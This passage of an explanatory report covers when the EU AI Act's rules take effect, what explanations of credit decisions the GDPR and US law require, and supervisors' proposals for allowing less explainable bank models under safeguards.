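| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Use of sensitive data to detect bias | 27 July 2026 |
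| General transparency rules, such as telling people that they are dealing with AI | 2 August 2026 |
| Transparency to deployers, accuracy and human oversight for listed uses such as credit scoring | 2 December 2027 |
| Fundamental rights impact assessment for listed uses | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk requirements for AI in regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

Kowalski (2026), a partner at the law firm DAC Beachcroft, noted in August that the Commission's guidance on which systems count as high-risk was also still a draft, and advised companies to continue preparing.

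Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* gives people a right to an explanation when a decision based on a listed high-risk system significantly affects them and they believe it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can ask the deployer to explain the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. It is hard to say when this right takes effect. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 86* gives the date as 2 August 2026, and the 2026 amendments did not change the article.

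However, the rules that define a high-risk system do not apply until December 2027. Under the amended transition rules, a system already in use by then falls under the Act's high-risk regime only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Public authorities have until August 2030 to make their systems comply. The right to an explanation therefore probably has little practical effect yet, although no court appears to have settled the point.

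The transition rule could also discourage improvements. A private bank that starts using its boosted trees in 2026 can keep them after December 2027 without meeting the new requirements. If it later replaced them with a clearer model, the requirements would apply to the replacement.

### What an explanation of a credit score must contain

People in the EU already have a right to an explanation of some automated decisions under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The Court of Justice set out what this right includes in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit-scoring firm Dun & Bradstreet found that her finances were not good enough.

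Austria's data protection authority ordered the firm to explain the logic of the assessment. The firm replied that the logic was a trade secret. It had told CK only that it gave certain social and demographic data equal weight. The score it sent her showed very good credit standing, which did not fit the refusal.

An Austrian court found that the firm had broken the law, but the city of Vienna declined to enforce the decision. CK sued, and a Vienna court appointed an expert to work out what information she needed. The expert's list included the mathematical formula, the value the firm had given her for each factor, and the ranges of data that received the same value. To let her check this, the firm would also have to list scores it had calculated by the same rule over a year.

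The EU judges instead held that the firm must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that CK can understand which of her data it used and contest the result. A complex formula or a detailed account of every step would not be enough, because neither is concise and easy to understand. The judges suggested that the Vienna court could accept an explanation of how far different personal data would have changed the result. This is a counterfactual explanation, which the bank could produce for its boosted trees.

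The ruling therefore does not force lenders to use interpretable models. But the explanation must describe the procedure the firm actually used, so a post-hoc explanation that misdescribes the model should fail. The judges also held that complexity does not excuse a firm from explaining. If the bank could not adequately explain its boosted trees, it could not defend them by saying they are more accurate than its scorecard.

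Trade secrets and other people's data can still limit what an applicant sees. The firm must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in each case and decides how much to disclose. The Court of Justice rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access whenever it would reveal a trade secret, because a country cannot fix the outcome of this weighing in advance. An authority can therefore check a secret formula that the applicant never sees, though the applicant then has to trust that check.

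This right covers only decisions that a computer makes without real human involvement. Adding a loan officer may not be enough to exempt a lender, because in *SCHUFA* (2023) the same court held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on the score. Article 86 of the AI Act will also cover decisions that people make on the basis of a high-risk system's output.

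### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and the regulation that implements it, US lenders that refuse credit have long had to state the specific main reasons or tell applicants that they can ask for them. The reasons must be factors the lender actually considered, so it is not enough to say that the applicant's score was too low. Official commentary on the regulation says that more than four reasons are unlikely to help, and that the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant.

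A US lender could therefore give the reason as "level of debt", whereas a lender following the EU judges' suggestion would write "we would have approved you if your debts had been £2,000 lower". The US applicant learns which factor to improve but not by how much, and might repay £500 and be refused again.

The duty has no exception for a model that predicts defaults unusually well. A lender using a scorecard can read the reasons from the points the applicant failed to get, but one using boosted trees usually needs a method such as SHAP to rank the factors. If SHAP gives different "main reasons" depending on which other borrowers it uses for comparison, the lender will find it hard to show that the reasons in its letter are accurate.

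### Less explainable models under safeguards

Banks also have to satisfy supervisors that a model is safe to rely on, an area called model risk management. In September 2025, Pérez-Cruz and colleagues found that only a few national authorities had specific guidance on it. The main US guidance dated from 2011, and few of the documents mentioned explainability by name. Most implied it, for example by saying that directors should understand a model well enough to challenge it and that independent staff should check that its design makes sense. The review covered a draft of Canada's guideline, but the regulator published the final version that month, to take effect in May 2027.

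Under such guidance, supervisors expect banks to examine risky models more closely, and they count complex models as riskier. Banks can therefore face stricter demands for explanation when they use models that nobody can explain.

Authorities also disagree about models that banks buy from other companies, so the same neural network could be unacceptable in one country and usable in another. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates says that a model is not fit for purpose if the bank using it does not fully understand it. Japan's regulator accepts that a bank may have to check a bought model using the best information available. US guidance allowed banks to rely more on changing a bought model's inputs to see how its outputs respond, and on comparing its results with other models' results.

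Pérez-Cruz and colleagues propose that supervisors openly recognise the trade-off between explainability and performance. As a first step, developers would have to justify choosing a complex model over a simpler one, as the European Banking Authority had already suggested. They could do this by comparing the two under widely varying conditions.

The more far-reaching step is a waiver. A supervisor could allow a model that falls somewhat short of the explainability standard if it performs "unambiguously and significantly better" than simpler ones. The supervisor would consider how risky the use is and require safeguards:

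- frequent tests, some by outsiders, of whether the model gives stable results
- continuous monitoring of its outputs
- stronger human oversight and control of data
- automatic shutdown in extreme or unexpected conditions
- for the most consequential uses, readiness to stop using the model as soon as a serious fault appears

The imaginary bank might not qualify for the waiver, because its boosted trees' AUC is only 0.015 higher than the additive model's. If the bank tested both models on 10,000 borrowers, of whom 300 defaulted, the standard error of each model's AUC would be about 0.015, as large as the gap. Using the same borrowers for both models makes the estimated difference more precise, but the bank would still need to show that the gain would persist in a recession. The waiver also requires a judgement about how large a gain is "significant", and the paper gives no figure.

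The safeguards mainly protect the bank and its customers as a group. Even if a banking supervisor granted a waiver, the bank would still have to give individual applicants reasons under the GDPR or US credit law.

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues are more cautious about models that calculate regulatory capital, the funds a bank must have to absorb losses. A model that underestimates risk leaves the bank with too little capital, and banks have a reason to prefer such models because capital is expensive. However, banning complex models would remove the incentive to develop ones that might measure risk better. They therefore suggest allowing complex models only for certain kinds of loan, or setting a higher minimum for their results.

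The international Basel III rules already have such a minimum, set at 72.5% of the capital required under the standard formula. Suppose a bank would need £100 million under that formula and £60 million according to its own model. Under Basel III, it needs £72.5 million. With a stricter floor of, say, 85% for models that are hard to explain, it would need £85 million. The bank could still use its model, but it would have to hold £12.5 million more capital than under the current floor, and an error in the model could do less damage.

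These are proposals for supervisors to consider, not current rules. They also assume that complex models perform better, which Pérez-Cruz and colleagues acknowledge is not always true. If a bank's complex model is no more accurate than a simpler one, comparing the two will show this, and no waiver will be needed.

### A fixed priority for each sector

The finance proposals tie the required level of explainability to the particular use, while other guidance sets priorities by sector. *Opting for the technical solution*, from PANELFIT, an EU-funded project on data protection in research and technology, says that accuracy may matter more than explainability in healthcare, that explainability is much more crucial in policing, and that the two matter about equally in recruitment. This ranking comes from guidelines published in 2019 by SHERPA, another European project.

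This is quick to apply and broadly matches how the citizens' juries voted, but one sector can include very different uses. In policing, an explanation matters more for software that recommends whether to charge someone than for software that reads number plates, whose output an officer can check against the photograph.

PANELFIT has a more useful rule for cases without a trade-off: if an understandable algorithm and an opaque one can provide the service equally well, the organisation should choose the more interpretable one. The organisation can apply this rule without ranking principles, but it has to build and test a good interpretable model. It also has to decide what counts as interpretable, which PANELFIT says is difficult.

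### Whether assessments change designs

An assessment might lead developers to improve a system, but it is difficult to show that it did. The manufacturer of the heart device added a yellow result between green and red, which addresses one of the reviewers' concerns. Brusseau reports the change without saying that the review caused it, and wonders whether yellow would reduce patients' confusion or add to it. Brusseau also points out that companies solve many such problems for commercial reasons. A manufacturer that wants to sell its device in Japan has to make sure it works for Japanese patients, whether or not a philosopher raises the question.

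Better evidence would come from comparing similar projects with and without an assessment, or from recording each design before and after one. The record would have to include the options the team rejected. Otherwise, a team that always intended to use boosted trees would look the same as one that chose them after a serious comparison.

Critics worry that assessments become paperwork. The risk is greatest when an organisation assesses itself, keeps the result private and has already built the system. The EU's changes to the fundamental rights impact assessment may reduce the work but could also make it more routine. According to the text the Future of Life Institute reproduces, deployers may refer to or reuse parts of an existing data protection assessment, and the EU's AI Office will provide a questionnaire, including through an automated tool. Reuse saves deployers from answering the same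 question twice, but a data protection assessment that a bank wrote for its old scorecard may contain little about what applicants lose when the bank switches to boosted trees.

Forms still have some use. The heart-device team needed one to stop debating and reach a conclusion, and an authority investigating a complaint needs a record of what the organisation knew. But most forms lack a question whose answer could rule out the preferred model. The European Banking Authority's suggestion comes closer to providing one, because a bank that has to justify its boosted trees against a simpler model must train that model and report its results. A supervisor can then repeat the test and may find that the simpler model does just as well.
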